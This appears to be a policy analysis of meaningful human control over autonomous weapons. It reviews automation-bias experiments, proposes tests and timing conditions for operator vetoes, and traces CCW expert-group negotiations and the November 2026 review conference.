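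Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people played a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the symbol for one image shown again without it. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. In 61.9 per cent of these cases they also went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire a missile, although they had been warned in the robot's introduction that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

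The results probably differ partly because the cadets could look at the aircraft again, while Holbrook's participants could only compare the robot's opinion with their memory. This is a guess, since the samples and tasks also differ in other ways, but it suggests that an operator who can't check a proposal will often accept it.

People also defer to other people. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their choice, at almost the same rate whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group that answered again without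 advice, so some might have changed their choice anyway. Still, adding a second human to approve targets may not help much if that person hears the first one's opinion before forming their own.

None of these experiments tested L3 or L4 as they would work in a weapon. Participants gave their own answer first and had to change it to follow the machine. An operator at L3 sees the machine's proposal first and may never form an independent view. At L4, a supervisor has to act to oppose the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger with a veto.

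Combat also involves fear, exhaustion and pressure from superiors, which a survey can't reproduce. The advice in these studies was wrong about half the time, whereas an operator might work for months with a system that is nearly always right, and would probably become less watchful. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. On the other hand, real operators know their equipment, can sometimes wait or ask a colleague, and know that people may die. So none of the percentages is an estimate of how often soldiers would approve a wrong target.

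### Interfaces, explanations and training

Amoroso and Tamburrini add three requirements to the levels of human control: an interface that lets operators understand the situation, explanations of why the machine proposes a target, and training in the system's limits.

The interface should give operators access to the information the program used, in a form they can understand. The authors recommend sensors that extend a person's own senses as well as sensors whose data an algorithm turns into objects. An operator who sees only an icon labelled "truck" can only believe the label or not, but one who sees a camera image may notice a stretcher beside the truck. The evidence for this requirement is indirect but fairly encouraging. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best against automation bias make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify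 it independently.

The evidence on explanations is more mixed. Schwarz describes a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow. An explanation that highlighted the snow would expose this fault, but one that read "wolf, 94 per cent" would leave it hidden and might reassure the user. Kahn and colleagues report that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This is a problem for time-critical weapons, because an operator with seven seconds can hardly use more than a simple explanation.

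Training should cover conditions in which the weapon performs worse, such as changed surroundings, enemy machines and cyberattacks. Training can also do harm, as when the Patriot crews learned to trust their system. The West Point results suggest that good training helps, but the researchers accept that they can't show it caused the difference in bias between the cadets and the public. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and the two surveys were three years apart. The difference in bias remains after adjusting for practice scores.

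In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm most. If their background caused this reliance, a short course could backfire by making operators more trusting, and they might need a longer one to become more careful.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside a laboratory it often would be. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate. Operators may put the same misplaced trust in a weapon's test results, so their training needs to show them how the weapon fails in conditions like the ones they will face.

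### Signs of nominal control

An inspector could check whether human control exists in name only by looking at how long operators have for each decision, what they can see, how often they refuse, and whether a refusal still has any effect.

Without records, outsiders can't judge how much time operators have to decide on a target. Journalists first reported that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets generated by Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Logs showing when the system proposed each target and when somebody approved it would help settle such disputes.

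A quick decision can still be a careful one, because a good aid saves work. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on diagnosis, participants decided faster with AI support, though those facing higher stakes took longer than the others. But a decision must take at least as long as looking at the target and what is around it, so if looking takes 20 seconds, someone who approves in two seconds has not done it.

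To check whether the operator has enough information, the inspector can view a proposal known to be wrong on the operator's screen and see whether anything there would reveal the mistake. If a bus and a troop carrier appear as the same icon, more time won't help the operator tell them apart.

There is no single correct rate at which operators should refuse a weapon's proposals. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of industrial decision support, notes that researchers usually judge reliance by whether the machine's suggestion was correct, because they have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate. Suppose 2 per cent of a weapon's proposals are wrong. The chance that 100 independent proposals are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so an operator who approves all of them may have done nothing wrong. For 300 proposals the chance is about 0.2 per cent, so approving all of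 them would be very suspicious.

Armies rarely know the true error rate in combat, so a better test is to insert false targets in exercises and count how many the operator rejects. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The test must also count the correct proposals that the operator rejects, since someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the false ones. Wrongly overruling a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues write that the *Vincennes*'s combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification.

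The checks differ by level:

| Level | Time and information | Test in an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A current view of the target and its surroundings, and time to search them | A civilian appears after the operator has chosen the target. Does the operator break off? |
| L2 | An image of every candidate, and time to compare them | The tester changes the order of the list, or includes no lawful target. Does the choice just follow the order? |
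| L3 | The sensor image beside the proposal, and time to examine both | The program proposes a false target. Does the operator refuse, and does the weapon hold fire if nobody answers? |
| L4 | An alert when an attack begins, and enough time to stop it | The weapon starts a simulated attack on a false target. Does the abort take effect before impact? |

These tests mostly concern the fail-safe role. An operator could reject every false target and still never consider sparing a lawful one. Schwarz thinks only a human can do that out of mercy or pity. Inspectors could ask operators to explain some of their approvals afterwards. The explanations would at least show whether the operators had thought about the people in the target, and a court could question the operators about them.

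### A veto that comes too late

As an illustration, suppose a weapon at L4 begins an attack 10 seconds before impact. The supervisor needs 4 seconds to notice, 5 to judge whether the target is lawful, and 3 for the abort command to reach the weapon and turn it away. These steps take 12 seconds in total, so the supervisor could not stop the attack in time, even though she has an abort button and the authority to press it.

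Allowing exactly 12 seconds would not be enough either, because a person's speed varies. If her total time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, she succeeds in about 16 per cent of attacks when she has 10 seconds and in half when she has 12. She needs about 15.3 seconds to succeed in 95 per cent.

A loud alarm could cut the time to notice from 4 seconds to 1, which would bring the average total to 9 seconds, just inside the limit. Designers could also get the total down to 10 by allowing only 3 seconds for judgement, but this would take time away from the one step that requires a human. If the attack can wait, it would be better to start the alert earlier, or to move the weapon to L3 so that it holds fire until she answers.

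A veto that works in a test can fail when the supervisor has more to do. Suppose she oversees two weapons, and has 20 seconds to abort an attack but needs only 12. Both weapons would pass an inspection that tested them separately. But if they begin attacks at the same moment and she deals with them one after the other, the second abort takes effect after 24 seconds, four seconds too late.

### Decision time and workload as conditions

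This is a good reason to include time and workload in the "if" part of a bridge rule. A rule based on the example might allow L4 only if the supervisor gets an alert at least 16 seconds before impact and never has to handle more than one attack at a time. Time pressure also affects the quality of the decision. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on programmers who use AI tools, cites seven studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. A supervisor who has just enough time to veto an attack may therefore be less inclined to do so.

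The condition should concern the time available to the operator for each decision, which engineers can measure before deployment. A minimum time spent on each decision would be easy to get around, because an operator could wait it out without checking the target. The right minimum would also vary with the target, since a warship in an empty sea is quicker to check than a truck on a busy road.

Armed forces will object that they buy these systems to save time and staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A limit on workload would reduce that saving but need not eliminate it, because much of the gain may come from collecting and sorting information before anyone has to decide.

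Missile defence is the harder case, because a salvo can leave a ship's crew less than 16 seconds to deal with several simultaneous attacks. Applying the condition strictly would remove the exception for L4 in the situation where states would want it. States could exempt these weapons from the condition, but they should then not count the veto as protection against a wrong first shot, and they should test how quickly the crew can stop the gun from firing again.

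## Who agrees the exceptions, and what states have accepted

A navy can write sensible conditions for its own ship's gun, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree together on rules for how much human control is enough. In September 2026 the parties to the CCW accepted that humans must exercise control over autonomous weapons, and in November they gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument. They are still far from agreeing on how much control any particular use requires.

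### A treaty with a list of exceptions

The treaty that the two authors propose would have four parts:

- a general duty to keep every weapon under meaningful human control
- a strict default of L1 or L2
- exceptions in the form of bridge rules, with a duty on any state that relies on one to notify the other parties and give its reasons
- verification that states keep to the levels they have declared.

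The general duty covers cases that the exceptions handle badly. A ship's gun might meet every condition of the L4 exception and still alert its supervisor only two seconds before impact. Other states could object that nobody really controls the gun.

Agreeing an exception is a separate step from relying on it. States might agree once that guns firing only at incoming missiles over open sea may operate at L4. A government that later buys a new gun would notify the others and explain why it fits. Requiring everyone's consent for every new gun would soon cause long delays. But if notice alone were enough, a government could claim the exception for a gun that also fires at small boats, and the others could only complain. A workable treaty would probably need something in between, such as a period for questions followed by an opinion from independent experts.

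Verification is the hardest part because, although inspectors can count missiles, the level of control often depends on a software setting that a crew can change after the inspectors leave. The South Korean sentry turret looks the same from outside whether or not it waits for a human command. Examining a weapon's sealed logs after an incident may be more realistic. A government might accept this because the logs could also clear it of a false accusation.

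Governments are wary of even modest disclosure. On the last afternoon of the GGE's work in September 2026, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the group's report required states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A log of timings would contain none of these, but it would reveal how fast the weapon attacks, which an enemy would want to know.

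### Letting each state review its own weapons

The main alternative to a common list is for each state to review its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because of the words "some or all", reviewers can attach conditions to an approval. For example, they could approve a munition for use at sea but not in towns, or only for searches of a few minutes.

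National review has advantages. Reviewers can see secret test results that a government would never show to a conference, and they can act quickly. The commander who has to stop tanks near a village would be better off if her own government had already approved the more discriminating munitions under strict conditions than if 128 states were still discussing them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that the criteria differ between states, and that a government can waive or change its own, as the urgent-need waiver in the American directive shows. Suppose two allies buy the same munition for attacking supply vehicles on a road. One ally's reviewers allow it to search for half an hour and attack by itself, while the other's require an operator to choose each vehicle. A civilian driver's protection depends on which army controls the road. Since states seldom publish their reviews, the allies may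 not know what each other has decided.

IHL contains no explicit test of how much human control a weapon needs, so a national reviewer who asks whether L4 is enough has little to measure it against. A defender of national reviews could answer that states apply most of IHL through their own judgements. Each army judges proportionality for itself, and nobody proposes an international list of acceptable ratios. But for proportionality, states at least share a legal test, however vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini's list would provide a measure for human control, and national reviewers would still test each gun before their government claimed an exception for it.

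Not every state is bound by Article 36. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the GGE that each state would conduct legal reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". Austria wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

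### The right variables without any levels

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and kept revising it as states commented. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists what the group had provisionally accepted, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

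The text requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. States "should" provide it through several measures:

- They limit "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- They confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to "military objects".
- They ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters "without human intervention", including by learning in real time.
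- They ensure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

These are largely the variables of a bridge rule. The types of targets are a "what" property, and the perimeter is a "where" property. The limit on duration restricts loitering, and the provision on mission parameters restricts one kind of learned decision-making. The measures do not address whether planners chose the target in advance or whether the weapon operates in a swarm. They mention civilians only as people the perimeter and the restriction on targets should protect, so an area full of civilians triggers no stricter requirement.

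The larger omission is that the text does not set a level of control for any combination of target, environment and mission. For example, a gun on a frigate might be allowed to fire at missiles within five kilometres for as long as an alert lasts, while a supervisor watches. A munition might search four square kilometres of a city for two hours and attack the first armoured vehicle it finds. Nobody approves the munition's target, but it has every kind of limit on the list. It has a target type, a time limit, a perimeter and a maximum of one engagement, and it disables itself if it finds nothing.

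A critic of the munition could still cite another part of the text, which prohibits using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Two hours in a city may well fail that test, but the state that launches the munition would be the first to judge whether it does. Under the Amoroso and Tamburrini proposal, the munition would be unlawful regardless of its effects, because it operates at L5 where the rule requires L1 or L2.

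### The dispute over "context-appropriate"

The phrase "context-appropriate" can mean that every context has a minimum of human control that states should work out together, or that whoever uses the weapon decides what suits the context. Governments that disagreed about this could all accept the phrase for a while.

The United States still did not accept the concept at a GGE session in 2025, where it questioned a background paper that seemed to treat the concept as well settled. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the US delegation called it a new term and denied that IHL required it. The Americans also opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", because states understood the words differently and a single standard would leave more room for different interpretations. They wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and specific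 measures for meeting them.

That diagnosis resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's complaint that meaningful human control was an empty box, because both treat the general phrase as too vague to settle anything. But Amoroso and Tamburrini would define it through levels of control that bind everyone, while the American approach would replace it with details of existing rules. The American approach produces new guidance about distinction and precautions, which might improve how armies behave. It would not require a human to choose the target unless existing law already does.

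### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The chair issued further versions in June and July 2026, and another on 3 September, the day before the group's mandate ran out. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, shows why he removed one paragraph. In the December text, that paragraph set out a duty not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" would have made existing obligations sound optional.

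Several delegations were ready to accept the remaining text. Switzerland called it the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against any further deletions, but more followed. On the Friday evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without officially missing its deadline, and the group adopted its report that night. The report is therefore officially dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

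The table compares the December text with the outcome, as far as the delegations' statements and the reports of campaigners establish it.

| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Uncertain, probably kept in part |
| Defined perimeter | Uncertain |
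| Restriction to military objects | Gone from the draft by August |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | In the draft hours before adoption, but absent afterwards according to France |
| Ban on use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Absent according to Brazil |
| Review of modified weapons | Absent according to France |
| Duty not to make or acquire weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed on 3 September |
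| "Ethical considerations" | Removed |

The limits on targets, time and area probably survived in some form, because they predate the rolling text. The GGE's 2023 report named limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, and the chair said on 3 September that one of the paragraphs on control was essentially in line with that report's language. A government that wanted to delete the limits would have had to go back on what it had accepted three years earlier. Brazil, Cuba, France and Mexico listed many losses in their speeches the following week, but not these limits. Panama, however, regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, which could include some of the limits.

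The provision on mission parameters seems to have been dropped at the very end. On the last afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining that it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a human had authorised. A week later, France listed limits on a system's changes to its mission parameters among the missing elements that needed more work by experts. Without such a limit, the other limits lose some of their value, because a perimeter restricts a weapon less if the weapon's software is allowed to change it.

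Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. It adds that the report no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil complained that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in all the earlier versions. The December version contains none of these words, so they must have been added or restored in 2026. Armenia still welcomed safeguards on reliability on 3 September, which suggests that the words were removed within the next two days.

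Removing "context-appropriate" from the phrase about control has advantages and disadvantages for a policy that varies the required control. The text no longer records that the required control depends on circumstances, or suggests that anyone should work out what each context needs, but governments also lose a convenient phrase for defending very little control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy described control and judgement as something humans exercise "directly or indirectly". If "indirectly" includes setting a weapon's targets and area before launch, the new phrase is compatible with the Dutch position that control in the wider loop is enough, and so with L5.

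### A line between a formation and a category

The group came close to a distinction that Amoroso and Tamburrini need. Delegations had asked what "specific group of targets" meant in the paragraph of the group's report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons. Before the adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the phrase refers to a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. On that understanding, a system still counts as autonomous if they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack.

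The same distinction separates the salvo against one line of tanks from the Brimstone missile searching a kill box. The two authors had only the word "traceable" to tell these cases apart. The chair's wording is more useful because a lawyer can ask the crew which formation they had identified, but it does not settle what happens when a fuel truck joins the line of tanks.

The chair also explained that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended. A sentry gun whose software can select targets and fire by itself would therefore seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon even while its owner requires a human command. The five-level scale instead rates the gun by its current mode. The two are compatible if the characterisation determines which weapons need a rule and the scale determines what the rule requires.

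The understanding is weaker than agreed text. Colombia wants future work to build on the chair's explanations as well as the report. But the characterisation allows later changes, and Türkiye, for one, had recorded its own understandings of several paragraphs.

### What governments want

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that its specific forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide", which rules out a common list. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought these weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

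Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations. It said the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. An L1 or L2 default does not require such control either, since it lets software steer the weapon once a human has chosen the target. Türkiye objects more fundamentally to any binding treaty, since it also said the group's work should not be a step towards one.

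The United States praised the report, especially its paragraphs on control and human judgement. It said the group needed more time on how existing IHL applies and on when states should review modified weapons. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions, voluntary exchanges about national practice, and perhaps subgroups on legal and technical questions. Such subgroups could draft bridge rules, because they would bring together people who know how the weapons work. But the United States asked for clarification of existing law and measures to support compliance with it.

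Austria had expected much more. It complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. It wanted a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". The ICRC also wants a binding instrument quickly. Its August proposal would draw one such line by limiting these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature.

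Support for negotiations has grown fast. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties, but decisions under the convention require consensus.

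### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an official from the organization accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

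Their proposal failed, and the talks ended early on Saturday the 21st. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, while diplomats said the Americans had sought a compromise.

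The same report lists Türkiye, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. France had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. These governments may have distinguished between what they wanted and what they thought Russia would accept.

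The compromise gives the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved the month before.

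A non-binding instrument could still contain bridge rules. States could declare that they will keep to L1 or L2 outside certain listed uses, and publish their reasons when they depart from this. Armies might train to such a declaration and manufacturers might design for it. But a government could drop it without legal consequences if it became inconvenient in a war, which is much the same weakness that Amoroso and Tamburrini see in national policies. Switzerland is open to combining binding and non-binding parts. The default could then be binding, but the basic exceptions would have to be binding too, because a non-binding declaration cannot release a state from a treaty duty.

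### Would states ever agree on the exceptions?

The GGE met formally for 30 days over three years and did not set a level of control for any specific use. A list of exceptions would require states to agree by consensus on distances, search times and software tests. An obvious objection is that they would never manage it. Either the strict default would then stay in place without exceptions, forbidding even missile defences that hardly anyone opposes, or armed forces would ignore it.

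Consensus among many states is hard to reach even when each is very likely to agree. If each of 128 states had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposed exception, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them accepted would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. With 30 states it would be about 74 per cent. In practice, governments do not decide independently, because they bargain, follow their allies and come under pressure when they object alone. Russia's conduct in November suggests that a determined government can withstand a good deal of that pressure.

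Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that negotiable exceptions make a strict rule easier to accept. A state that relies on Phalanx or Iron Dome would not sign a treaty that required a human to select each incoming rocket as a target, but it might sign one that allowed L4 for those systems and required strict control for everything else.

This is convincing for the first exceptions, which states would negotiate along with the default. A government with missile defences could refuse to sign until the exception was in the text, and governments that want the strict rule would have a reason to grant it. The frozen default is therefore unlikely to restrict the weapons that navies already depend on, and more likely to restrict ones that haven't been invented yet.

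There is no treaty on autonomous weapons today, so the consensus rule lets states that want freedom to use them protect it with a veto. Once a strict default is in force, a single party could use its veto to block every new exception for later weapons. Russia or the United States could foresee this, which would give them a good reason not to sign, or to demand broad exceptions at the start.

The choice between frozen and ignored leaves out another danger, which is that states demand broad exceptions and get them. One state might ask for an exception for radar-hunting munitions, another for border guns and another for drones that keep searching after jamming cuts the link. If each is willing to block the treaty, the easiest way to reach consensus is to grant all three requests. The treaty would then have a strict default but exceptions for most of the weapons that had made people want it.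 The requirement that every exception preserve the three human roles is meant to prevent this, but tired negotiators might not apply it strictly.

The reply will also probably work best with governments that favour control in principle but want to keep particular weapons. The American directive already exempts supervised defence from senior review, so an exception for L4 would fit existing practice. But the United States would lose the authority to approve its own offensive systems, and an exception for missile defence would not make up for that. Russia and Türkiye object to any new binding rule, so a better list of exceptions would not satisfy them.

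States could reduce the problem by not requiring consensus for every change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change recommended by its executive council takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days, and after an objection the parties can decide by a two-thirds majority. A similar procedure might suit a proposal to reduce the minimum distance between a gun and port from 20 to 15 kilometres. It would be a poor way to permit attacks on a new type of target, because a majority made up of states with weapons to use or sell could then remove the default over the objections of the rest.

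The CCW's rules limit vetoes a little. Only states that have joined a protocol may adopt amendments to it, so a government that stayed outside could not block new exceptions. Under Article 8 of the convention, which Panama wanted to explore, a majority of the parties can call for a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough if they all agreed to it. But the conference would probably follow the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, which would let a single state block the final text.

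Willing states could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They could choose their own voting rule and would probably agree on exceptions much faster. South Africa, South Korea and India have warned against splitting the discussion between forums, and Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. The treaty would still bind its members when they fought alongside those states. A member's navy could use its missile defences at L4 under the agreed exception, but its officers could not launch an ally's munition to search a road by itself, and the ally would have to plan for that restriction.
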